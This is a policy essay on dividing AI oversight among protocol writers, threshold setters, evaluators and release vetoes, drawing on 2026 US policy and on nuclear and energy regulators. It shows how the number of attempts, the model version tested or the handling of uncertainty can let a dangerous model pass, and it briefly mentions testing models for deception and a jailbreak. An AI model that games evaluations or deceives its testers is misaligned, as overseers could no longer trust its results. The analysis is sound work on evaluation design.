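# Separating Powers in AI Governance: Who Writes Safety Protocols, Sets Thresholds, Funds Evaluators and Can Block a Release

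## The five functions of AI oversight and who performs them now

Oversight of advanced AI means assessing what a model can do and how safely its developer (the company that trains and releases it) handles the model, with some power to hold it back if the findings are bad. Oversight focuses on frontier models, those among the most capable at the time.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out why these models might need their own rules. They worried about a model that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, cause catastrophic harm through cyberattacks or evade human control. They argued that such abilities can appear unexpectedly, and that once a model is widely available, its developer will struggle to prevent misuse or stop copies from spreading. They considered self-regulation an important first step that would probably not be enough. They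 treated setting standards, letting regulators see what companies are doing and ensuring compliance as separate problems.

AI oversight has five functions. A company, private body or government agency can perform one without performing the others, so "Who should regulate AI?" is a separate question for each function.

1. Writing technical protocols. A technical protocol is a written procedure for testing a model or for keeping it safe and secure.
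2. Setting thresholds. Someone decides which models the rules cover, and what result is good enough for release.
3. Evaluating. Someone runs the tests or audits the developer's safety practices. An evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that does this; developers' own staff also test models, but the word does not include them.
4. Holding the veto, which is the power to stop or delay a release.
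5. Supervising the evaluators. Someone decides who is competent and independent enough to do the work (accreditation), and may have a second team inspect a sample of cases again to test the first inspector (a backcheck).

Funding is a question to ask about each of the five functions rather than a sixth function, because the body that performs a function is often not the one that pays for it, and an agency can be given a function without enough money to perform it. The US government's testing centre has a budget of $15 million. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers this too small for assessing models systematically and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

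### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer has just finished training a model called Alder. The first decision is whether the rules apply to Alder at all, and that depends on a scope threshold that somebody set before the model existed. Lawmakers usually set this threshold in terms of training computation, the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

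A developer can estimate the total in advance. Training takes roughly six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Two of the six go into the model's prediction and four into working out how to correct it. If Alder has 500 billion parameters, uses all of them on every token and trains on 40 trillion tokens, the sum is

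6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which Alder slightly exceeds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, and Alder used twelve times that. Neither figure measures danger. Anderljung and colleagues proposed using very large amounts of computation only as an initial way to identify models that might be dangerous, and warned that better data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model.

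If the concern is biological weapons, the author of the technical protocol might decide that testers will set Alder forty laboratory-planning problems, allow ten attempts at each, give it web search and disable its trained refusals. Any of these choices can change the score. Before the tests begin, someone must also set an admission threshold, the test result or level of risk at which a model may be released or must be held back. For example, a model that solves twenty or more of the problems might be held back until it has stronger safeguards. A developer normally records such thresholds in its safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to safeguards.

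When the developer's own team runs the protocol, Alder solves seventeen problems, few enough to clear it. An outside evaluator with three weeks of access and better software tools around the model gets it to solve twenty-three, which is too many to clear it.

Whoever holds the veto must now act on this, and can do more than approve or block the release. Anderljung and colleagues expected that releasing with added safeguards would often be the right course. The developer may object that the evaluator did the work badly. If a body supervises evaluators, it can look into the evaluator's competence and ties and have a third team rerun ten of the forty problems. Otherwise, the developer ends up judging the evaluator that tested it.

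People often use "the threshold" for both scope thresholds and admission thresholds. A scope threshold determines whether the rules apply to a model, which may mean only paperwork and tests. An admission threshold determines whether the model can be released to the public. A badly placed scope threshold lets a dangerous model go untested or burdens a developer whose models are harmless. A lax admission threshold allows the release of a model that tests have already shown to be dangerous.

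The two jobs can also belong to different people, or one can be left unassigned. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order does not assign any official to decide what score should keep a covered model off the market.

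### The actors

- Developers: chiefly Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.
- The Frontier Model Forum: an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety practices.
- Private evaluators: among them METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Apollo Research, a London organisation known for testing whether models deceive the people who use them.
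- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI): an office of the Commerce Department that tests models by agreement with developers.
- The UK AI Security Institute: a British government body that also tests models by agreement and cannot block a release.
- The EU AI Office: the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and so has a statute behind it.

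CAISI, originally the US AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its conversion into a "pro-innovation" centre called CAISI. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses a newer name based on the president's preferred term for AI, but most 2026 documents still use CAISI.

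### Who does what in the United States in late 2026

Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, so the binding rules come from the states. The law firm Pillsbury names New York and California among those that have legislated. Under SB 53, which California passed in 2025, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report that covers, among other things, the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer picks its own tests and admission thresholds and does not have to use an outside evaluator. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, has a similar design. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, and that some bills would have government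 license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers.

Federal arrangements depend on developers' consent. Under the June order, a developer may ask whether its model is covered and may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) called it voluntary in form but stressed how much machinery it creates, including a review window that the government manages. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finished the detailed framework in August but had not made it public. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know. The federal government may well have a working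 threshold for deciding which models are covered, but nobody outside a small circle can say where it lies.

A second set of promises dates from 29 September, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as formalized self-regulation. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, pointed out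 that the White House task force charged with implementing the accord has no statutory authority.

How much an evaluator sees therefore depends on the developer. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers employee-level access, but the pilot programme that followed looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

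The public record of government testing is thin. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (Fortune, 2026). Its director resigned in July after three months in the post (Stanciuc, 2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The PBS News version, *AP sources* (2026), adds that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre may still do good work, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

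Law and practice differ most on the veto. By law, the developer decides when to release a model. Yet on 12 June, ten days after the order that disclaimed any licensing, the government issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5 that in effect suspended access to it worldwide. According to Sexton, another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) concluded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had in effect created a licensing regime. That term may not fit, since a licence normally comes with published conditions that an applicant can try to meet.

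The remaining function is supervising the evaluators, and no public body in the United States is assigned to do it. The closest equivalent is the accord's board committee, which belongs to the company being evaluated. This gap is a concern when developers are giving evaluators more work. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found open questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

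In the table, the second column contains legal duties and powers, and the third contains what companies and agencies do without a legal duty.

| Function | Law | Voluntary practice | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing technical protocols | SB 53: large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, whose content they choose | Developers write their own; CAISI helps with guidelines and voluntary standards; the NSA runs classified cyber tests | Developers; taxpayers for CAISI and the NSA |
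| Setting thresholds: scope | SB 53: 10²⁶ operations, with a revenue test for the heavier duties | The NSA director designates "covered frontier models" for voluntary federal testing | Taxpayers |
| Setting thresholds: admission | SB 53: large developers must disclose their thresholds; no law fixes the level | Each developer sets its own | Developers |
| Evaluating | SB 53: no duty to engage an evaluator, only to disclose how far evaluators took part | Developers' own teams; METR and other private evaluators by invitation; CAISI by agreement | Developers for their own teams; taxpayers for CAISI; varied for private evaluators |
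| Holding the veto | No approval needed before release; the Commerce Department has suspended a model through export controls | The developer's management, with a board committee watching under the accord | Developers; taxpayers for Commerce |
| Supervising the evaluators | Nobody | The developer's board committee receives the evaluators' reports under the accord | Developers |

The companies disagree about how to change these entries. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five developers and found that they differ most over slowing or stopping a model. Anthropic wants a new agency that can test frontier models and block releases that carry a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI wants to expand CAISI into the government's central testing body but has not said whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. Microsoft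 proposed a licensing regulator in 2023. Google prefers an industry-funded body, supervised by the government, to which developers would certify their own models.

Other plans resemble Google's. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the administration may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its own members. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI take a similar approach. Meta rejects any review before release. It offers the government partly trained models and technical staff during training, and its statement does not mention external audits.

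## The case against one actor holding funding, standards and thresholds, and its limits

In the United States, a developer can write the protocol for testing its own model, set the admission threshold and pay for the testing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want to move some of these decisions to a standards body they would create together. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The body would set safety standards, define which models need evaluation and accredit auditors (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, in Chinese).

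The case against concentrating these functions begins with the developer's interest in the outcome. A developer that holds back a model immediately loses customers and perhaps investors. If it releases a dangerous model, much of the harm falls on other people, possibly much later. Staff who care a great deal about safety may still feel this pressure. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) cites Anthropic's decision to drop a safety guarantee for new models, which the company justified by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and alleges that developers have reinterpreted requirements they had set for themselves.

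Control of one function can cancel the effect of another. A strict admission threshold achieves little if the developer also chooses a test that few models can fail, and setting the threshold above any score a model is likely to reach makes even a demanding test largely ineffective. A scope threshold can exempt the model from both the test and the admission threshold, and the funder can cut the budget until the testers have time only for the easy cases.

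So an honest evaluation does not protect the public by itself. A dangerous model can still go on sale even when the outside evaluator follows the protocol exactly and everyone involved tells the truth.

### The same model under different rules

Suppose testers give a model a set of hazardous tasks, with ten attempts at each, and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The model solves 12% of the tasks. The developer must hold the model back if the admission threshold is 10%, but can release it if the threshold is 20%. The evaluator's work is the same either way, so whoever set the threshold decided whether the model could be released.

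The author of the protocol can get the model released without touching the threshold. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and assume that it is the same for every task and that attempts are independent of one another. All ten attempts fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. Therefore

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.12, which gives p = 1 − 0.88^(1/10) ≈ 0.013.

With one attempt per task, the measured success rate is about 1.3%, well below the 10% threshold, so the model passes. The table gives the results for other numbers of attempts.

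| Attempts per task | Measured success rate | Decision at a 10% threshold | Decision at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | Release | Release |
| 8 | 9.7% | Release | Release |
| 9 | 10.9% | Hold | Release |
| 10 | 12.0% | Hold | Release |
| 18 | 20.6% | Hold | Hold |

At the 10% threshold, the release decision depends on whether testers allow eight attempts or nine. A protocol author could defend either number, and an outsider would have trouble proving that the author chose one to get a particular result.

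If the model always solves the same 12% of tasks and never solves the others, it scores 12% however many attempts it gets. Most real models probably fall between these extremes. Allowing ten attempts makes sense if the concern is a patient attacker who can keep asking, but a single attempt may be more accurate if the concern is an ordinary user who asks once and acts on the answer.

Developers can reach incompatible results even when they act in good faith. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how two similar models could fall on opposite sides of a threshold because their developers measured dangerous capabilities differently, so one developer would pause its release while the other went ahead.

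Some critics make the stronger claim that self-governance is a contradiction in terms. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, compares it to a football team refereeing its own match, or to drivers issuing their own licences. On this view, a licence has to come from someone other than its holder. The comparison works well for admission decisions but less well for testing, because a company that tests its own model can still get accurate results and fix real faults. The practical argument about incentives is enough to justify outside control, and it leaves room for developers to do useful safety work of their own.

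### A proposal to separate specifications, infrastructure and evaluation

The most direct attempt to apply this argument to the design of an institution is *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). It was a reply, in July 2026, to a proposal for an industry-funded standards body that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had just made. It argued that such a body could work if its designers separated three functions, structurally and financially, from the beginning. Nguyen had been the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi chief AI advisor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

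They assign the three functions as follows:

- Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for them.
- Infrastructure is the shared equipment and software for testing. Developers would fund it, possibly through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results are comparable.
- Evaluation would go to institutions with a record of serving the public interest. Their example pairs RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit. Together these would coordinate evaluators in government, universities and nonprofits.

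The division deals with the 12% example fairly well because the specification would state the number of attempts and the admission threshold, and developers could not use money to influence either. Developers would still contribute engineers and computing equipment, the resources they have most of.

Other parts of the proposal try to stop developers from regaining control in other ways. Developers would commit money and model access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers would make evaluators less likely to treat the job as a step towards employment at a developer. Nguyen and colleagues also want early certificates to cover a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a single test result soon goes out of date when the model changes. They want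 the body to say openly that its first evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

The proposal's "specifications" include both the technical protocol and the admission threshold, so one body outside the industry could still control both. The proposal also does not assign the veto or identify a source of neutral money. Congress and philanthropists are the obvious candidates for funding, but some of the philanthropic money in AI safety comes from people who have invested in AI companies.

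The industry-funded infrastructure could also recreate the problem that the neutral specifications were meant to solve. Test software determines many details that a specification may leave out, such as how long a model can work on a task or whether a run that crashes counts as a failure. A few such defaults could move a model's result from 12% to below 10%. Specification writers would need the power to inspect and change the software, and enough engineers to do so.

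### Three agencies that governments split

Governments have acted on a version of this argument three times, each time breaking up an agency that promoted or profited from the activity it regulated.

A 1954 law made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later succeeded it as regulator. NRC's *History* explains that the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements so heavy that they would hold back a new industry. The NRC discusses the results frankly in its official histories.

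The clearest case concerns emergency cooling. If a large pipe broke and a reactor lost its coolant, backup systems had to flood the core before it melted. The AEC planned a test reactor to find out whether they would, but repeatedly moved money from the project to the fast breeder reactor, a new design the agency wanted to develop. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran small preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core, and about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break that had drained the original coolant.

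According to the NRC's account, the AEC tried to keep these results quiet and withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, utilities were pressing for faster licences and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. The AEC then published interim safety criteria before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The same agency controlled the research budget, the test results and the safety criteria, and its wish to promote nuclear power influenced all three.

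The story does not show that AEC regulators were indifferent to safety. The regulatory staff took the test results seriously, even though the model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the tests differed from real conditions in other ways. The interim criteria in effect limited how much heat reactors could produce, and after 135 days of hearings the agency made only small, though important, changes to them. The NRC's historians fault the AEC mainly for acting hastily to protect public confidence and avoid delays when it should have acknowledged the uncertainty.

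The AEC had already tried separating promotion from regulation internally, putting them under different officials in 1961 and at different sites in 1963. In 1974 Congress separated them by law, giving regulation to the NRC and development to another agency. Independence was only part of the motive, since Nixon had asked for a new agency during the energy crisis partly to speed up licensing. Even after the AEC's internal changes, its commissioners could overrule their safety staff for the sake of development. The 1974 law ended that by giving the NRC the final word on safety.

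According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the NRC began operating on 19 January 1975. A little over four years later, about half of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Congress had separated the agencies, but staff who moved to the NRC had brought many of the AEC's habits with them. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, including key officials below the top level, and concluded that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

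The commission also blamed many problems that had little to do with promoting nuclear power. The NRC required applicants to analyse accidents in which one system failed, but not those in which two failed independently. It paid too little attention to operators' training, and many inspectors did not understand their own enormous manual. Twenty years later, *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), a report by the watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of letting serious safety problems go unfixed for years out of deference to the industry.

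No US commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979. The 1974 split does not deserve much of the credit, because the accident led to better operator training, new equipment and a system in which nuclear companies inspect one another.

The **US Minerals Management Service (MMS)** leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated the safety of their drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and started an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that its immediate cause was mismanagement by BP and its contractors. It also found that MMS had let revenue take priority over safety and lacked the money and expertise to keep up with deepwater drilling.

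The revenue explanation may be too simple. AllGov's *Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (Minerals Management Service)* records bipartisan complaints that MMS failed to collect all the royalties companies owed, and extensive ethical lapses. An agency driven mainly by revenue would presumably have collected those royalties. Officials who had grown too close to the companies might have been lax about both money and safety.

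The Obama administration divided the agency's work among separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue. The presidential commission had wanted to go further and give the safety regulator a director with a fixed term and some protection from political pressure. The split removed a conflict of interest but did not supply the skill the agency had lacked. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau had made limited progress on long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

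The separation did not last, either. In July 2026 the Interior Department merged the leasing and safety bureaus again. Democrats and environmentalists said this reversed key reforms made after the disaster (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Senior lawmakers had warned that the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). It is too early to know whether they were right.

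Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2012, investigators commissioned by the Japanese parliament concluded that the disaster was man-made. They blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, and described a classic case of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. They also criticized the regulators' expertise and warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not solve the problem.

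Japan created a new Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012 and placed it under the environment ministry, with considerable independence. The authority wrote tougher standards and made every reactor pass a new review before restarting. In 2024 it rejected a restart application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 reactor. The refusal is better evidence for separation than a lack of accidents, because it shows that the authority can block a restart. But the separation coincided with a new law, tougher standards and public fear, any of which might explain the refusal.

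In all three cases, years without a major accident are weak evidence that the reform worked. Suppose the chance of a major accident is 2% a year. The chance of going fifteen years without one is then 74% (0.98¹⁵) if the reform changes nothing and 86% if it cuts the risk in half.

The three splits are also narrow precedents. Each government took responsibility for promotion or revenue away from the regulator, but none had separate bodies write rules, set thresholds and inspect companies. The NRC still does all three and also grants licences. These cases support keeping people who profit from a technology away from its oversight, but offer almost no support for dividing that oversight among several neutral bodies.

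### The case for keeping functions together

Companies hold much of the knowledge needed for oversight. Nguyen and colleagues concede this, and say that people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way are the scarcest resource. Hadfield and Clark, in *Regulatory Markets*, write that legislators and regulators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough, a problem they call a "technical deficit." A developer's engineers know which tools improve a model's performance and which of its refusals are easy to get around. An outsider who lacks that knowledge may write a test that looks rigorous but misses the danger.

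Inspection has the same problem. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC, though legally independent, often lacked first-hand information and had to rely on the industry's own records. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* warns that AI rules cannot really be enforced if the only capable auditors work for the companies they audit. This is a reason to build outside expertise, but until that expertise exists, formal separation may achieve little.

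A second cost of dividing these powers is that each body can blame another. Suppose a released model helps someone carry out an attack. The evaluator can say it followed the protocol. The body that wrote the protocol can say it never claimed to know what level of risk was tolerable. The body that set the threshold can say it relied on the protocol writer's description of the test, and the agency with the veto can say it saw a passing score. All of them may be telling the truth. With a single regulator, the public at least knows whom to hold responsible.

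Three Mile Island is another example. The damaged reactor had held an operating licence for 13 months, but several safety issues remained unresolved, and two offices within the NRC shared jurisdiction over it. The commission that investigated the accident called this a regulatory "limbo". It also criticised strict rules that stopped the NRC's commissioners from discussing licensing issues with some of their key staff. It recommended concentrating authority within the agency by replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator, and having an outside committee monitor the agency's performance.

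Handovers also take time, and in AI the delay can affect the quality of the result. If testers discover halfway through a 30-day review that a new software tool doubles a model's success rate, a body that controls both the protocol and the threshold can revise them the same day. Separate bodies would need to agree on the new method and then on what the new score means, and the developer might release its next model before they do.

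The 12% example is also a reason to combine two of the functions, writing the test protocol and setting the threshold. Under the same assumptions as before, a 10% threshold with ten attempts per task is as strict as a threshold of about 1% with one attempt, so the threshold has no meaning apart from the protocol. A body that fixed the threshold at 10% but let someone else choose the number of attempts would leave them largely in control of how strict the threshold is. Either one body should set both, or the body that sets the threshold should approve any change to the test.

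Finally, many regulators combine functions and seem to work tolerably well. The Food and Drug Administration writes guidance for testing medicines, reviews the results and decides whether a medicine can go on sale. In finance, the industry body FINRA and its predecessors wrote rules, inspected firms and disciplined them under a public agency's supervision (Cato Institute, 2026). Thomas wants AI developers to write binding rules for one another in a similar way. Being careful alone puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, which a shared rule would remove.

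These are strong objections to giving every function its own institution, but a weaker defence of letting developers decide. A medicines regulator may combine several functions, but unlike an AI developer, it does not sell the products it regulates. Developers acting together would no longer fear losing customers to a less careful member, but they would still share an interest in rules that all of them could meet cheaply. Their expertise is a good reason to consult them. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that developers' knowledge should inform the rules, but that those who benefit from weak oversight cannot write them.

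The objections about delay and shared blame are stronger, because each added institution makes both problems worse. These objections are reasons to have few institutions and to make one of them clearly answerable for the final decision.

### Concentration in government

Moving every function from developers to a government department would leave them concentrated. The AEC, MMS and Japan's nuclear safety agency were all public bodies. A government that wants tax revenue, faster growth, a lead over a foreign rival or early use of the technology for itself could approve a model too easily. Officials could also hold back a model because its developer had fallen out of favour.

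Some of this overlap already exists at the Commerce Department. It describes its AI testing centre as "pro-innovation", and in June 2026 it used export controls to suspend a model. One cabinet secretary therefore oversees promotion, evaluation and something close to a veto. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants government to have final authority over safety standards, but says penalties must not depend on political whims.

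Legally separating agencies does not rule this out, because a president can change a regulator's purpose without merging it with another agency. In 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules under an executive order that directs it to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power (Law360, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the agency's autonomy while urging regulators to license reactors faster (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

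Regulators can speed up licensing without weakening it. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes a rule, finalised in October, that allows applicants to support their applications with test data from reactor projects run by the Energy and War departments. Applicants must identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety, and the NRC still makes its own safety judgment. An AI regulator could likewise accept developers' test results and still make its own decision.

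Some proposals would divide the work within government. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that Britain's AI testing institute should be independent but should not become a regulator, because regulatory power would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Developers may well be more open with testers who cannot punish them. But testers without legal powers depend on developers for access, so this separation needs a second public body that can compel developers to provide it. Nguyen and colleagues would also limit the role of the intelligence agencies. A small group with security clearances could use secret information about threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests.

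## Writing the technical protocols

Developers have no common protocol for testing frontier models. Their association, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges in its report on third-party assessments that prescribed standards do not yet exist. Assessors design their tests differently, which makes results hard to compare.

### What a protocol fixes

A protocol first specifies the tasks used to test a model. The forum warns that questions about pathogens may measure ordinary knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, and that hacking exercises may test puzzle-solving more than the ability to carry out real attacks. Tasks can also be too easy to give any warning, or so hard that a dangerous model fails them.

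The protocol also specifies elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities with better prompts, software tools and repeated attempts. Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

Protocol writers also choose which version of the model to test. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and testers can use either the version the public will get or one without this training. The forum reports that this training often changes a model only superficially and leaves the harmful abilities within reach. Testing only the public version may therefore miss what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

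Access covers everything else the testers can see. To repeat a developer's test, an outside assessor needs the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical model, which the forum says is often hard to arrange. The forum advises developers to provide "only the minimum information necessary", which protects trade secrets but limits what an assessor can discover.

Finally, the protocol specifies how testers should report uncertainty, because a model can answer the same question differently on different days, and a slightly reworded prompt can change its score.

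Some of these choices are engineering decisions, and others determine how strict oversight is. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a developer eager to release a model and a critic eager to stop it. Both should want reliable scoring and complete records, so those are engineering decisions. They will disagree about how skilled an attacker to assume, because that choice affects how strict the oversight is.

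| Part of the protocol | Mostly engineering | Decides how strict oversight is |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Clear wording and consistent scoring | Which dangers to test for, and how hard to make the tasks |
| Elicitation | Working tools and a record of every setting | How much time, money and skill to assume an attacker has |
| Model version | Proof of which version the testers received | Whether testers also get a version without trained refusals |
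| Access | Secure connections and data handling | Whether testers see internal documents and the developer's own results |
| Uncertainty | Correct statistics | Who gets the benefit of the doubt |

The last row matters more than it may seem to. Take Alder again, the imaginary model that solved 17 of 40 laboratory-planning problems in its developer's test, where 20 would have held it back. If the 40 problems are a random sample of all problems of that kind, Alder's success rate is 42.5%, with a standard error of

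√(0.425 × 0.575 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.078, or 7.8 percentage points.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 27% to 58%. The limit of 20 problems, or 50%, falls inside that range. Alder passes if the protocol uses only the score, but fails if the protocol requires the top of the interval to be below 50%. That statistical requirement lowers the highest passing score from 19 problems to 14, even though the official limit is still 20.

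With 400 problems and the same success rate, the interval would narrow to about 38% to 47%, and Alder would pass under either rule. The developer and the critic could both welcome the bigger test, but they would still disagree about which rule to use when a result is close.

### Four possible drafters

Developers could draft protocols together, or leave the job to an open standards committee, an independent board or a government. The table describes how each arrangement usually works, with revision times from the cases that follow.

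| Drafter | Who writes the text | Who approves it | Who pays | How long revision takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers together | Their engineers | The members, or a public agency if the law requires it | The companies, and through them their customers | Potentially weeks without outside approval; over four years in one electricity dispute |
| Open standards committee | Volunteers, many of them sent by companies | The participants, by consensus or vote; in the EU, the Commission decides whether the standard has legal effect | Participants' employers, sales of standards and some public grants | Three years or more for the EU's AI standards |
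| Independent board | Full-time members and their staff | The board, with a public regulator watching | Listed companies, through a compulsory fee, in US accounting | From three weeks to a decade in US accounting |
| Government | Officials and experts they appoint | An agency or ministers | Taxpayers | Just over nine months for the EU's Code of Practice |

Developers have the knowledge to write the protocols and could move fastest, but they would be writing tests that their own models must pass. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critical blog post, points to two phrases in the proposal that Demis Hassabis made in July 2026. The first tests "would be developed in consultation with Frontier Labs", and the new body would only "eventually" write tests that developers had never seen. Hassabis had a good reason for wanting unseen tests, since developers can train a model to do well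 on questions they know about, but the proposal sets no date for them. The Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would face the same difficulty. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes it as modelled on the brokerage regulator FINRA.

### Industry drafting under public approval: electricity

The US electricity industry has drafted its own binding rules for almost twenty years. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes standards for keeping the power grid running, and a public agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject, but it does not write the standard. Utilities pay for NERC through charges that they pass on to customers, and FERC approves NERC's budget.

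FERC's *Order on Compliance Filing* (2011) describes the usual procedure. Someone requests a standard, NERC takes public comments, and a committee appoints a drafting team. The team tests and revises its draft, then puts it to a vote of industry members and other interested parties. The draft needs two-thirds of the vote, weighted by sector, to go to NERC's board and then to FERC.

FERC used its powers heavily from the start. NERC submitted 107 standards for the first round, and in March 2007 FERC approved 83 of them but ordered changes to 56 of those, according to FERC's *Interpretation of Transmission Planning Reliability Standard* (2011). FERC could therefore give the industry enforceable rules quickly while acknowledging that many still needed work.

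One of those changes led to a long dispute. A power line can safely carry only as much as its weakest component allows. FERC wanted owners to identify that component and, for critical facilities, to work out how much more power could flow without that limit. Some companies objected that this information would help electricity traders more than reliability. FERC replied that operators make better decisions when they know what is limiting a line, and that the requirement did not oblige anyone to buy equipment.

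FERC's *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration* (2010) describes how a NERC team then drafted the requirement, which won 70.01% of the vote in November 2008. Because some opponents had given reasons for voting no, NERC's rules required a second ballot. The drafting team told voters that it had to comply with FERC's directive whatever the industry thought of it. In December support fell to 57.37% and the draft failed. NERC started again with a version that left out the disputed requirement, and its board approved that version in May 2010.

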